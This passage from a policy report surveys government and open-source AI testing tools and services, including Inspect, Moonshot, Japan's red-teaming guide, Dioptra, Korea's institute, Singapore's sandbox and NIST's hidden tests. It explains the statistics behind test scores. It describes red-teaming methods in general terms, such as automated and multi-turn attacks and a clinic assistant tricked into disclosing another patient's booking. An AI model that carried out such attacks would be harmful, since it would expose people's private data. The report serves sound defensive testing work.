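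Published tests are also vulnerable to contamination, where a developer trains a model, deliberately or not, on web pages that contain the questions. This inflates the model's score. Inspect can't prevent it, but it keeps the questions separate from the software, so a company can use the published code with its own private questions. However, nobody else can then repeat the test on another model, which was one of the main reasons for sharing. Keeping the questions secret while still comparing models requires a trusted body to hold the questions and run everyone's model on them, as NIST does with hidden data in some of its testing.

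Public tests are still useful when contamination matters less. According to Arcadia Impact, testers run them to confirm they have connected a new model properly before a serious exercise, or to check a surprising result from another test.

On 18 June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its Engineering Playbook, which covers the work around the software. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* divides this work into five layers. "Evaluate" is Inspect itself, and "Isolate" is the choice of a safe environment. "Connect" covers the link to the companies whose models are being tested, including recording every call and controlling its cost. "Run" covers the researcher's computer, data and working platform, and "Scale" covers the very large machines that the biggest open-weight models need. The institute links to its own code where it has released it.

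The Playbook will mostly help organisations that want a testing department, such as a new government institute or a large company. A bank with one chatbot needs little of it beyond the advice on isolation. The Playbook doesn't include the confidential tests that the institute runs on frontier models.

### An invented example: 200 dangerous requests

Inspect reports a margin of error with most scores, and a company that ignores the margin can easily draw the wrong conclusions from those scores.

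The company's model should refuse dangerous requests. Its testers write 200 of them, and the model complies with 12, a rate of 6%. A different set of 200 similar requests would have produced a slightly different rate. The standard error measures the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one.

To calculate it, count each answer as 1 if the model complied and 0 if it refused. If the true rate is *p*, the variance of a single answer is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the average of *n* independent answers is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the standard error is the square root of that. The company doesn't know the true rate, so it uses the measured one:

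√(0.06 × 0.94 / 200) = √0.000282 ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points.

In about 95% of such tests, the measured rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. Here that is 3.3 points either way, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 9.3%. This formula is less accurate when the rate is close to zero. For yes-or-no results, the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* guide recommends the Wilson interval, which Inspect can also calculate. The Wilson interval here is about 3.5% to 10.2%.

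The company now trains a new version and tests it on 200 fresh requests. The model complies with six, a rate of 3%, and the marketing department would like to announce that the company has halved the risk. The new rate has a standard error of 1.2 points. To find the standard error of the difference, square the two errors, add them and take the square root:

√(1.7² + 1.2²) ≈ 2.1 percentage points.

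The improvement is therefore 3 points, give or take about 4, so the new version could be anywhere from 1 point worse than the old one to 7 points better. If the two versions were equally safe, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. The new version is probably safer, but the test doesn't establish it. The company would need around 750 requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 6% to 3%.

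A developer can better compare two versions of a model by giving both the same 200 requests and looking at the ones they treat differently. Suppose the new version refuses six requests that the old one accepted, and accepts none that the old one refused. If the versions were equally safe, all six changes would go the same way only about 3% of the time, so this result is fairly good evidence of progress. With seven improvements and one new failure, the chance of a split at least that uneven is about 7%. This method works only if the developer did not train the new version on the same 200 requests. Otherwise, the test shows little more than that the new version refuses those requests.

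A tempting shortcut is to ask the old questions again. Asking each of the 200 requests five times produces 1,000 answers, and putting 1,000 into the first formula gives a standard error of only 0.75 points. But a model that has refused a request once will probably refuse it again, so the extra answers add less information than new requests would. Statisticians describe this likeness with a correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if two answers to the same request are no more alike than answers to different requests, and 1 if they are always the same. With *m* answers to each request, a total of *N* answers is worth only

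*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 1,000 answers are worth about 333, and the standard error is 1.3 points. Even with endless repetition, the company could never learn more than it would from single answers to 400 different requests. A thousand new requests would bring the error down to 0.75 points.

Inspect avoids this mistake by default because it averages the repeated answers to each request before it calculates the standard error. It doesn't detect rewordings, though, so if 20 of the requests are versions of the same one, the testers have to label them as a group and select a "clustered" standard error.

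A criminal can ask five times, so the company may also want to know how many requests succeed at least once in five attempts. Inspect can calculate this too, and the result will usually be higher than the average success rate.

None of these margins covers mistakes in grading. If the grader mistakes 2% of refusals for compliance, a model that complied with 8 of the 200 requests will score about 12, and a third of the apparent failures will be the grader's errors. Somebody should therefore read all 12 answers, and a sample of the others in case the grader missed any compliance. The margins also don't cover dangers that the testers left out. If all 200 requests were in English, the company can't use the interval of 2.7% to 9.3% to predict how the model will respond to requests in Arabic.

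### Who uses Inspect

The best evidence that Inspect is used comes from organisations that specialise in testing AI. CAISI used part of it to test DeepSeek's model. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, dropped its own testing framework after a three-month trial and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. It said some of the features would have taken it months to build. METR, another independent evaluator, built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes code to it. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect.

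AI companies also use Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute's list of add-ons includes Petri, Anthropic's framework for testing how models behave in invented scenarios, and a tool from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models.

Most of this information comes from the institute, which naturally quotes satisfied users. But the claims are specific, and METR and Apollo Research would be unlikely to tolerate false ones about themselves. These claims support the conclusion that Inspect has become a common tool among specialists, including those in more than one government.

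There is much less evidence that ordinary companies use Inspect. When it was launched, Amanda Brock, the head of the non-profit OpenUK, said its success would be measured by the number of companies using it, according to Silicon Republic's *UK releases open-source platform to boost AI safety testing*. The UK AI Security Institute says that companies around the world use its tools, but gives no number. The named users are nearly all testers, governments and AI developers. A bank could be using Inspect without telling anyone, since nobody has to register to download it.

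### Whether private tools make it unnecessary

Application developers already have other free tools, several of them more popular. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares their features, but not how many faults each finds. Users of GitHub, where programmers share code, can mark a project with a star. Stars are a rough guide to popularity but don't measure quality.

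| Tool | Maker | Best suited to | GitHub stars, 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI | Testing and red-teaming a finished application each time its code changes | 26,998 |
| garak | NVIDIA | Scanning a model for a broad range of known weaknesses | 9,967 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Scripting attacks that run over several turns of conversation | 4,777 |
| Inspect | UK AISI and Meridian Labs | General evaluations of models and agents | 3,209 |

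These tools overlap with Inspect but mostly do a different job. The three private ones help testers attack a system, and garak comes with a large set of attacks. Inspect is mainly for measurement, and is stronger when a tester needs to run an agent in isolation, compare several models under the same conditions or keep a detailed record. A government would have had trouble justifying the expense of building another attack scanner. Inspect is easier to justify because Apollo Research had built a similar framework for itself and was glad to abandon it.

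Another argument for a public tool is that all three private tools belong to companies that make AI models. A bank that uses Promptfoo to test a chatbot built on an OpenAI model is relying on the model's maker for the test. The risk is limited because the code is open, so anyone can inspect it or continue it independently. But the owner decides which attacks to add next and how much to offer for free. Promptfoo's free edition currently covers 10,000 test prompts a month. The British institute has no model to sell, although public money can run short too, as its support for Inspect Evals has shown.

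For the bank, Promptfoo is probably the better place to start, since it tests the finished chatbot along with the bank's own instructions and documents. Inspect would become more attractive if the bank let the chatbot take actions, such as moving money between accounts. The bank would then need an isolated copy of its systems where the chatbot could make mistakes, and staff who could write Python. Singapore designed Project Moonshot for companies more like the bank.

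## Free tools and guides for companies that build on existing models

A bank could build its chatbot on a model that did well in every government test and still launch an unsafe product. Government experts test what a frontier model could do, whoever uses it. The bank's customers will use the model only with the bank's additions, such as documents and filters, and each addition can create a fault or remove one.

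For example, a bank's chatbot may accurately copy a mortgage rate from a two-year-old document. If it can look up balances, the bank's permissions determine whose, and a well-behaved model won't make up for permissions that are too broad. The bank can also make a model's weakness fairly harmless. A model's ability to hack is less worrying in a chatbot that cannot run software and has a filter that blocks everything except banking questions.

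The users and the purpose also change the risks. In its list of harms for companies that offer AI services, *Trends and risk of AI and how to mitigate them* (Nimura, 2025) includes a recruitment system that favoured male applicants and a chat tool that gave a lawyer false information. The lawyer put the information in a court document and was fined. Neither case involved an attacker, and the same false information would have done little damage if someone had used the tool for casual trivia.

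The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) advises companies to red-team the whole system even when somebody else has tested the model thoroughly. This advice is sound but takes a lot of work to follow. A task force that included Fujitsu, NEC and Microsoft reported in the institute's *AI セーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書 (2025 年度版)* (2026) that tests of the model alone miss accidents that come from document searches, outside tools or permissions, but that the workload grows enormously when a company tests everything. The companies wanted guidance on how much testing is reasonable.

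### Project Moonshot

Singapore's free tool for testing applications is Project Moonshot, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority and its AI Verify Foundation launched as an open beta on 31 May 2024. An official said at the time that organisations only needed to connect the toolkit to their application and choose from ready-made criteria (Abdullah, 2024, *S’pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety*).

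Installing Moonshot requires a particular version of the Python programming language, a separate download of test data and, for the web interface, another piece of software. A compliance officer would probably ask a programmer for help with this. Once it is installed, the officer can do most things in a web browser, while programmers can use typed commands or call Moonshot from their own code.

The user first connects Moonshot to the application, so that it can send messages and collect the replies, and then chooses benchmarks. A single test, called a "recipe", consists of questions with target answers, a way of measuring the replies, a grading scale and sometimes a template for wording the questions. A "cookbook" is a set of recipes. The subjects of the ready-made tests include accuracy, bias, toxic language and invented facts. A company can also write its own recipes, so the bank could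 load its 500 questions about overdraft charges.

Moonshot's attack modules are small programs that automatically generate hostile messages for red-teaming. Some follow fixed rules, and others use a language model. Testers can also write their own modules. According to the *Project Moonshot* page in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, testers can attack several applications at once, and developers can set tests to run automatically whenever they change their code.

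Moonshot then produces a report with grades and interactive charts, along with a file of the raw results. The raw file is more useful for finding out why the application lost marks, because the charts don't show whether the chatbot insulted a customer or misunderstood one.

Singapore also wanted the tests to suit its own population. Some benchmarks check whether an application understands local languages or cultural contexts, and the Government Technology Agency contributed a tool that recognises vulgar terms in Singlish, the local form of English, which a filter trained on American English could easily miss. Singapore has since gone further with human testers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a red-teaming challenge that the Infocomm Media Development Authority ran on multilingual and multicultural bias, covering nine countries and their languages. People are probably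 better at finding such bias than a fixed list of questions, since an insult can depend on who says it and to whom.

Moonshot was at version 0.7.6 in early February 2026, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* page. Its developers were still changing the code, but the tool remained in beta 20 months after its launch, so users should expect some problems. It had 308 stars on GitHub, about a tenth as many as Inspect had nine months later. The OECD page's section for users' experiences with Moonshot is empty. As with Inspect, there is little public evidence that ordinary companies use Moonshot.

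Singapore later published a Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models, and Moonshot includes a guided workflow for running the kit's tests, with ready-made cookbooks. A company that follows the kit doesn't have to find its own benchmarks, but it still has to judge whether the ones provided fit its product.

### Japan's guide, applied to a clinic's booking assistant

Moonshot provides attacks, but a company has to choose which ones matter to its business. The Japanese guide is mostly about how to make that choice. The institute revised the guide in March 2025 (version 1.10) after red-teaming a system that answers questions from a collection of documents. The guide is mainly for managers and executives at companies that build or provide AI systems. It divides red-teaming into 15 steps across three processes: planning, attacking and reporting.

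Suppose a clinic wants an AI assistant to handle bookings. Patients log in and type what they want, a rented model interprets the request, and the assistant reads and changes the clinic's calendar. It also uses a leaflet to answer questions about the clinic's services.

**Planning.** The manager responsible for the assistant writes a proposal covering the exercise's purpose, schedule and cost, which the clinic's executives approve. The manager then forms a red team. Its central member is the "attack planner/conductor", who must be independent of the manager. The team also needs experts on the system and its field. For health care, the institute suggests doctors, pharmacists, nurses or lawyers who know medical law. If nobody at the clinic knows how to attack an AI system, the clinic can hire an outside firm under a contract that protects confidential information.

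The team first writes a plan. To prepare it, they map how information moves between the patient, the model, the calendar and the leaflet, and note which filters already exist. They can test the rented model only from the outside and must respect its provider's terms, including any limit on the number of requests. They also choose whether to attack the live assistant or a copy. Attacking the live assistant might cancel real appointments, so the clinic would be wise to use a copy with invented patients, although the copy may not behave exactly like the original. Before testing starts, everyone agrees when to stop the exercise and whom to tell about an urgent fault.

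The team first lists what could go wrong, then works out how an attacker might cause it. The institute requires the team to consider seven topics: harmful output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, and robustness (stable behaviour when the input is unusual). The required level for each depends on the system. The clinic would require a very high level of privacy, because even the time of an appointment with a cancer specialist reveals something about a patient's health.

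A security expert would think of that risk immediately, but a nurse might think of one that the expert would miss, such as the assistant offering an appointment in three weeks to a patient who mentions chest pain while booking. The institute asks teams to consider users who get harmful information by accident, as well as deliberate attacks.

The team carries out the attacks in three stages. It first sends the assistant many known attacks, usually with automated tools, to learn which types work. These tools report many false successes, so an expert has to check the results by hand. The team then adapts the promising attacks to the clinic's set-up. Finally, it runs them against the whole system to see whether a bad answer from the model leads to real damage. For instance, the model may agree to cancel a stranger's appointment, but the patient is safe if the calendar software blocks the request.

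Language models don't always give the same answer to the same message, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. The institute recommends deciding beforehand what counts as a success and how often to repeat each attack, but it doesn't give a number. If an attack works with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is

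1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If an attack works 5% of the time, a single attempt will miss it 19 times out of 20. Twenty attempts have a 64% chance of revealing it, and 59 have a 95% chance. The team can't repeat every attack that many times by hand, so the clinic would do so only for the worst risks, such as the disclosure of medical information.

The team records what it sends and receives throughout the exercise. Afterwards, the clinic deletes the temporary accounts and restores any defences it relaxed for the test.

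The third process, reporting, produces two reports and a plan. The attackers write a results report on what they tried, what worked and whether the clinic's staff noticed, and other departments check it for factual errors. The manager then writes the final report, estimating how likely each attack is and what it would cost the business. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025) explains this division. Separating the reports keeps arguments about money out of the factual record, but it also lets the manager, who wants to launch the assistant, decide how serious its faults are, so the clinic's executives would do well to read both.

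The last deliverable is an improvement plan, which the executives must approve. The institute suggests emergency, interim and permanent measures. For example, if the assistant had revealed a stranger's booking, the clinic could switch off the lookup feature that day, add a filter the next week, and then rebuild the connection so that the assistant can reach only the logged-in patient's bookings. The clinic can do all this without help from the model's maker, and the permanent fix will still work if the maker replaces the model. The team may then attack again to check the fix.

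Few clinics have the staff to carry out all 15 steps. A software company that sells the same assistant to hundreds of clinics could do so more easily. The institute suggests that buyers can also consult the guide when they procure an AI system. A clinic could ask its supplier for the results report and who carried out the attacks. The institute also provides samples of the scenario list and both reports, based on its own exercise, but only in Japanese.

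### The Japanese institute's own tool

In September 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute released free software called the AI Safety Evaluation Environment. Companies had struggled to turn the guides into test questions, which took expert knowledge and much trial and error, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The tool came with questions already written, and companies can use it as it is or adapt the code for their own tools.

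The tool combines an automatic test with a questionnaire. The test sends 258 questions to a model or application, and a second AI model judges whether each reply fits a description of a good answer to that question. Someone at the company fills in the questionnaire, which has 92 items on matters that a conversation can't reveal, such as who is responsible for the system and whether anyone can check its records. The tool then scores the system on ten topics, including privacy, fairness and security, and plots the scores on a radar chart, a web-shaped diagram with one spoke for each topic.

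Part of the chart therefore depends on what the company reports about itself, so a manager who ticks every box will get a better score whether or not the procedures exist.

The clinic could replace some or all of the standard questions with its own. For example, it could ask when a Mrs Sato is coming in, and specify that a good answer gives no information about other patients. The clinic would write these questions in a spreadsheet, and its staff could do the rest on screen without programming. Companies on the task force praised this, but they found the tool slow and wanted the most serious warnings to appear first. They also asked for ready-made questions for medicine, law and finance, and for questions that reflect Japanese ideas of decency and of what is suitable at different ages.

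The tool does not carry out the attacks described in the guide. It handles only text, and its fixed questions can't imitate an attacker who changes tactics after each reply. The institute has worked on software that could, and *マルチターン自動レッドチーミングとAISI国際ネットワーク* (Semitsu, 2025) presents its work with partners on automated red-teaming over several turns of conversation. But in April 2026 the task force still listed linking the evaluation tool to automated red-teaming as future work. For now, the guide refers companies to outside tools, including Moonshot, Inspect, PyRIT and garak.

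AI agents are another gap. The task force expected companies to combine several agents in one product and wanted a way to find which component had caused a fault. In July, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) added items on agents to its companion guide on what to evaluate. These help a company decide what to look for in an agent, but the company still has to find software to test for it.

### Dioptra and how the tools compare

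Dioptra, the American tool, is for more technical users. NIST released it as free software in July 2024 to help developers and their customers find out how well AI models withstand attacks. An engineer chooses a model, an attack and perhaps a defence, runs the experiment, and measures how much worse the model performs. The experiment might test, for example, what happens when someone has tampered with the training data so that a car's vision system mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. This is a serious concern for a company that trains its own model, but the clinic rents one and cannot see the training data, so it would get little from Dioptra.

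| Tool | Intended user | What it tests | Skill needed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Moonshot (Singapore) | Developers, compliance teams and owners of AI systems | Language models and applications built on them | Some technical help to install; a web browser afterwards | Grades, charts and a file of raw results |
| AI Safety Evaluation Environment (Japan) | Companies that build or provide AI systems | Text-based models and applications, and the company's procedures | Little programming; knowledge of the field to write good questions | Scores on ten topics and a radar chart, with no pass mark |
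| Guide to Red Teaming Methodology (Japan) | Managers and executives at those companies | The whole application | Expert attackers and specialists in the field | A plan, two reports and an improvement plan |
| Dioptra (United States) | Engineers and researchers | Trained models under attack | Programming and machine learning | Measurements of how much an attack or defence changes performance |

The tools that require the least skill also produce the tidiest reports. This is partly good design, but a company may mistake a tidy report for proof that its product is safe.

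### How much a tidy report can prove

The Japanese institute set no pass mark for its tool because the level of safety a system needs depends on what it is for. The tool is mainly meant for comparing the same system before and after a change. Several companies on the task force were unhappy about the lack of a pass mark, because they have to explain to their managers and customers why a product is good enough. Without a threshold, some firms put off using AI, while others go ahead without enough thought. The institute treats a pass mark as a question for the medium or long term.

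The companies have identified a real problem, but a general pass mark would be a poor solution. If the clinic wrote 50 privacy questions and its assistant answered 49 correctly, the assistant would score 98%, even if the one wrong answer told a stranger about a patient's cancer appointment. The tool gives equal weight to all the questions a company writes itself. The institute's own questions have different weights, but a company can't change them to suit its product.

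Some members of the task force proposed a better approach, which was to separate failures that are unacceptable in any system from those whose importance depends on how the system is used. The clinic could then refuse to launch its system after a single privacy failure but still tolerate an occasional clumsy answer about parking.

Even a perfect score proves less than it seems to. Suppose that the assistant passes all 258 automatic questions. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the *p* that solves

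(1 − *p*)^258 = 0.05,

or about 1.2%. If the clinic receives 500 messages a day, that could mean nearly six bad answers daily. The scores for single topics are weaker still. Spread evenly over ten topics, the questions would come to about 26 each, and a perfect result on 26 questions is compatible with a failure rate of almost 11%. These figures also assume that patients write messages like those in the test, which is unlikely, since the institute wrote its questions for no particular industry.

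The calculation is less certain with attackers, because they search for a message that works instead of choosing messages at random. The Japanese institute warns in its guide that a red team has limited time and money, so a real attacker may succeed even if all the team's attacks fail.

Both Moonshot and the Japanese tool can test either a model on its own or a finished application. A supplier could test only the rented model, without the clinic's instructions or calendar, and produce a report that looks much the same as one for the finished application. Anyone who receives such a report should ask exactly what the tester connected, and on what date.

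The easy tools are still useful. A company that would never start a 15-step exercise may well discover in an afternoon with Moonshot that its chatbot swears at customers or invents prices. Easy tools also suit repeated testing, which is important because the maker of a rented model can update it at any time, and an assistant that was safe before an update may behave differently afterwards. If the clinic runs the same questions after every update, a sudden drop in the score is a useful warning, even without a pass mark.

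Before launch, the clinic also needs someone who knows how a clinic works to decide what the assistant must never do, write questions to test this, and read the answers. It needs someone else who is skilled at attacking the system. Free software can save both of them time, but the clinic still has to find them. Many small companies have no such people and would need to hire a testing firm.

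## The case for testing services open to ordinary developers

A small company may not know which testing firm to hire. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said that companies naturally ask "who can I trust as a tester?", according to The Edge Singapore. The company also has to pay the tester and convince its customers that the result is meaningful. Supporters of public testing services think governments should help with all three, for economic reasons at least as much as for safety.

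This view is strongest in South Korea and Singapore. Participants at a Korean newspaper's roundtable in October 2026 argued that the country should use safety and trust to stand out in world markets, rather than treat them only as a matter of compliance (정, 2026, *한국, AI '모럴 리더십' 잡아야”…안전·신뢰를 수출 경쟁력으로*). The panel included the head of a testing firm, who has an obvious interest in the idea. Kim Myung-joo, who runs Korea's AI Safety Institute, made a more modest version of the argument in January 2025, when he promised to act as a "Sherpa" helping companies past the barriers to offering AI services globally, according to Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*.

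In Singapore, the argument starts from the country's small size. Josh Lee of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, said in Andrews's *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives* that Singapore could lose business if it regulated too quickly, because companies could take advantage of different rules elsewhere. Singapore becomes useful to foreign companies by offering them a place to test AI.

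Suppose a Korean software firm wants to sell the clinic's booking assistant to a hospital in Singapore. The hospital has no reason to trust the firm's own tests, and the firm doesn't want to pay for new ones in every country it sells to. A test that both countries recognised would solve both problems. It would also help this firm more than it would help Google, because hospitals already know Google's name.

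The Singaporean schemes below provide good evidence for the claim that small companies lack testers. The claim about exports is still mostly a hope. In November 2026, Kim described foreign recognition of Korean results as a goal and said his institute planned to align its criteria and methods with those of other major countries.

### Korea's institute and the test of Kanana

The Korean institute acts as a collaborator, not a regulator. It assesses risks, while companies and ministries decide whether to launch a product or restrict some of its features, Kim said in an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. It also advises companies on international evaluations, certification and foreign regulations, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* page. Few other safety institutes list export advice among their duties.

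Between January 2025 and April 2026, the institute evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models. Its best-known test was of Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from Kakao, which runs Korea's most popular messaging app. The institute conducted the test with the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a Korean standards body. In December 2025, the science ministry announced that Kanana had scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3 on various safety benchmarks, as MLex reported in *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025).

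This kind of result helps a domestic company, but Kanana had fairly easy competition. Both foreign models dated from 2024, and their makers had not designed them for Korean users. The comparison shows that Kanana did well against older models of similar size, but not how it compared with the models a Korean customer might have chosen instead in December 2025.

Kakao has since used public test material for its own publicity. In August 2026 it tested its small Kanana-2 models on AssurAI, a benchmark for risks specific to Korean language and society, and announced that they had come first among models of similar size. Kakao had itself developed AssurAI with TTA and the university KAIST in a ministry project, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*. A company that helps develop a benchmark has an advantage over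 its rivals even if it never trains its model on the questions. A foreign buyer would be right to give this result less weight than the institute's.

Korean tests are still worth having. Kim said the same model can get different safety results in English and Korean, so a foreign test score isn't enough to show how safe a product is for Korean users. Without these tests, a Korean start-up would have to write its own Korean questions, and a large American developer might not write any.

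It is less clear whether an ordinary company can ask the institute for a test. Kim said that the institute had taken part in evaluations for Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI to use. But neither its policy page nor the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* page gives an application procedure, a fee or a waiting time. The assessment page is about risks that need national attention, such as help with chemical weapons or models that evade human control, so the clinic's booking assistant is unlikely to qualify.

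Kim doesn't think the institute should test such products itself. He said that it could not carry out every safety evaluation, and that specialist firms should each handle their own field while the institute helped them reach an international standard. Testing whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals takes different skills from testing whether a chatbot is addictive for teenagers. The work is already partly divided this way. A reporter who visited the institute and the private firm Selectstar found Selectstar red-teaming AI services that companies use, while the institute tested new models for dangerous abilities (정, 2026, *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*).

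The institute may soon also offer Korean companies a shared test facility that is cut off from outside networks. It has asked the government for the facility and would supply the computers and testing tools. The facility would be especially useful for testing AI agents, because a tester has to run an agent through long tasks many times, which takes a lot of computing power.

In 2026 Korea also signed agreements with three of the companies whose models Korean developers build on:

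- The science ministry's April agreement with Google DeepMind covers safety frameworks and testing methods.
- The institute's own agreement with OpenAI, signed on 17 June, covers shared methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields. The two will also run joint evaluations using the institute's Korean test data.
- The ministry's agreement with Anthropic, announced a day later, provides for red-teaming of AI agents, tests of safety and misuse in Korean, and a faster exchange of information about cyber threats.

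These terms come from 이 (2026), *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. They could help a small developer indirectly, because the institute now has a contact for reporting faults in the model the developer rents. But the agreements are mostly plans. According to Digital Today, OpenAI and the institute had not yet settled their specific tasks and schedule when they signed.

### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

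In Singapore's scheme, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and its AI Verify Foundation introduce companies that use generative AI to private firms that specialise in testing it. The government does none of the testing itself.

The organisers began with a pilot in February 2025. Each application had to use at least one language model or multimodal model, and had to be in use or heading for launch. The tester had to come from outside the company and test the application itself, not just the underlying model. By May the organisers had paired 17 companies with 16 testers. The participants came from ten industries and nine countries or territories, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* (2025).

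In July 2025 the organisers made the scheme permanent and named it the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The name is confusing because the scheme provides neither an isolated test environment nor a regulator's approval. Testing takes place on the company's or the tester's computers, and regulators may observe unless the company objects.

Companies apply to take part. The organisers introduce each accepted company to suitable testers, and the company chooses one after discussing terms. The two then have three months to finish the testing and write a case study, which the organisers publish.

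According to the AI Verify Foundation's overview for applicants, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the guidance and introductions are free, but the tester may charge. The organisers said they were working towards paying part of the fee, on conditions that would include doing the testing in Singapore. The overview gives no amount, so a small company can't assume that public money will cover the bill.

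The company has to give the tester access to a working product, but it doesn't have to publish the results. Only the company and the tester see them, unless one of the two asks to share them with the government and the agency agrees. The published case study describes the system, the risks, the tests, the difficulties and the effort involved. This arrangement is sensible for a bank that would never publicize its chatbot's mistakes, but it also prevents outsiders from counting how many faults the testers found or how many the companies fixed.

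The scheme's value as a service is limited because each test must add something new to what the organisers already know, such as a different industry or a new type of risk. The first clinic with a booking assistant might well get in, but the tenth would have little to add. The organisers are trying to learn how to test applications and to pass the lessons on, which is a reasonable use of public money but doesn't provide a test for every company that needs one.

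As a result, the scheme had supported tests of only 30 applications, from 14 sectors, by May 2026, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The pilot accounts for 17 of these and the latest group for the other 13, so the permanent scheme seems to have supported about 13 tests in its first ten months.

Many of the users were not small. The latest group includes Changi General Hospital, which had testers examine a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment guidelines and doses, and the technology arm of the Thai bank Kasikorn, whose chatbot must handle staff who mix Thai and English. It also includes younger companies such as MangaChat, which makes a chatbot for children's emotional support. A company like that probably benefits much more than a hospital from an introduction to a competent tester.

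### What the companies and testers learned

Companies in the pilot cared most about accuracy and robustness, compliance with their industry's rules, and harmful content. Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in products open to the public. Most wrote questions for the particular product, and many added red-teaming or simulated unusual cases, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. This raises some doubt about the usefulness of the ready-made benchmarks in the government-backed Project Moonshot, though Moonshot also accepts a company's own questions.

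Testers mostly relied on human reviewers or a second language model to mark the answers, and many participants said the second model needed controls. The organisers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results (EDB, *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*).

Several testers found it harder to decide what to measure than to measure it. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS called running tests and computing numbers "the easy part". Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI said that companies have to define good behaviour as carefully as bad behaviour. The clinic, for example, has to specify that the assistant must never reveal another patient's appointment, and also what it should do when a patient's daughter calls on the patient's behalf. A tester can't make that second decision for the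 clinic.

These lessons come from the organisers and from firms that sell testing, all of whom benefit if companies believe that testing needs experts. But companies that build applications also took part, and the finding that ready-made benchmarks are of little use was inconvenient for the organisers.

One customer was Standard Chartered, a British bank with a large business in Asia. Mohammed Rahim, one of its data executives, told Andrews that the pilot had let the bank compare its own approach with an outsider's and evaluate the model systematically. In autumn 2025 the bank had still not moved the application beyond a trial, because it was working through what it had learned. That suggests the test had some influence, although a large bank might have been just as slow without it.

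### NIST's hidden tests

In the United States, NIST opened its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026 to people with a model to test or a dataset to test models on. Anyone who accepts its rules can apply to take part in either of two tracks.

In one track, an organisation gives NIST a dataset that nobody else can see and a useful task to perform on it. NIST runs leading models on the task and reports how well they did. In the other track, a developer submits a model, and NIST runs it on all the suitable tasks. The developer learns how the model compares with others on the same data under the same scoring rules, without having to organise the tests.

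NIST keeps the data hidden to prevent contamination. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model can really answer 60% of them. If 200 of the questions were on a web page in its training data, and it memorised the answers, it will get all 200 right and 60% of the other 800. Its score will be 68%. In general, if *p* is the model's true rate of success and *c* is the share of questions it has memorised, the score will be

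*p* + *c*(1 − *p*).

A weak model therefore gains more from contamination than a strong one, and two models with quite different abilities can get similar scores. If the developer never sees the questions, *c* should be close to zero. Hiding the data also lets testers use material that its owner could not publish, such as medical images.

Even when the questions are hidden, a developer could inflate a score by submitting ten versions of a model and advertising only the best. Suppose each version has a true success rate of 70% on a test of 400 questions. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or 2.3 percentage points. If luck affected each version separately, the best of the ten would score about 73.5% on average, even though all ten were equally good. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the versions would get many of the same questions wrong. A tester can reduce it further by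 limiting how often a developer may submit.

The first tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, all involve analysing images. The quantum task uses quantum dots, tiny structures that can trap single electrons, and the public safety task is to recognise events in video. NIST launched with results from a single model, and at first it will accept only "a very limited number" of further tests and models (NIST, 2026). It hopes to have hundreds of tasks eventually.

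These tasks measure performance much more than safety. A model that interprets genomic images correctly 95% of the time may still give a criminal dangerous advice, and nobody in this programme tries to make it do so. Accuracy matters for safety when someone relies on the answer, as a laboratory might with genomic data, but a good result here isn't evidence that a developer's safeguards work. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page also warns against expecting similar performance on new tasks.

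For the companies in this report's examples, the data track is more interesting. A group of clinics could write a few hundred realistic booking requests, keep them secret, and learn which of the leading models handles them best before renting one. But they would have to persuade NIST to take the task. In the early phases, NIST will choose data providers partly by how easy their tests are to add and partly by how much those tests would matter. The clinics would still have to test the finished assistant.

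### What each scheme costs a company

| | South Korea's institute | Singapore's sandbox | NIST's AITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is under test | Mainly models | Finished applications | Models |
| Who does the testing | The institute, sometimes with TTA | A private firm | NIST |
| Money | No published price | Free introductions; the tester may charge; limited public funding | No fee in NIST's published overview |
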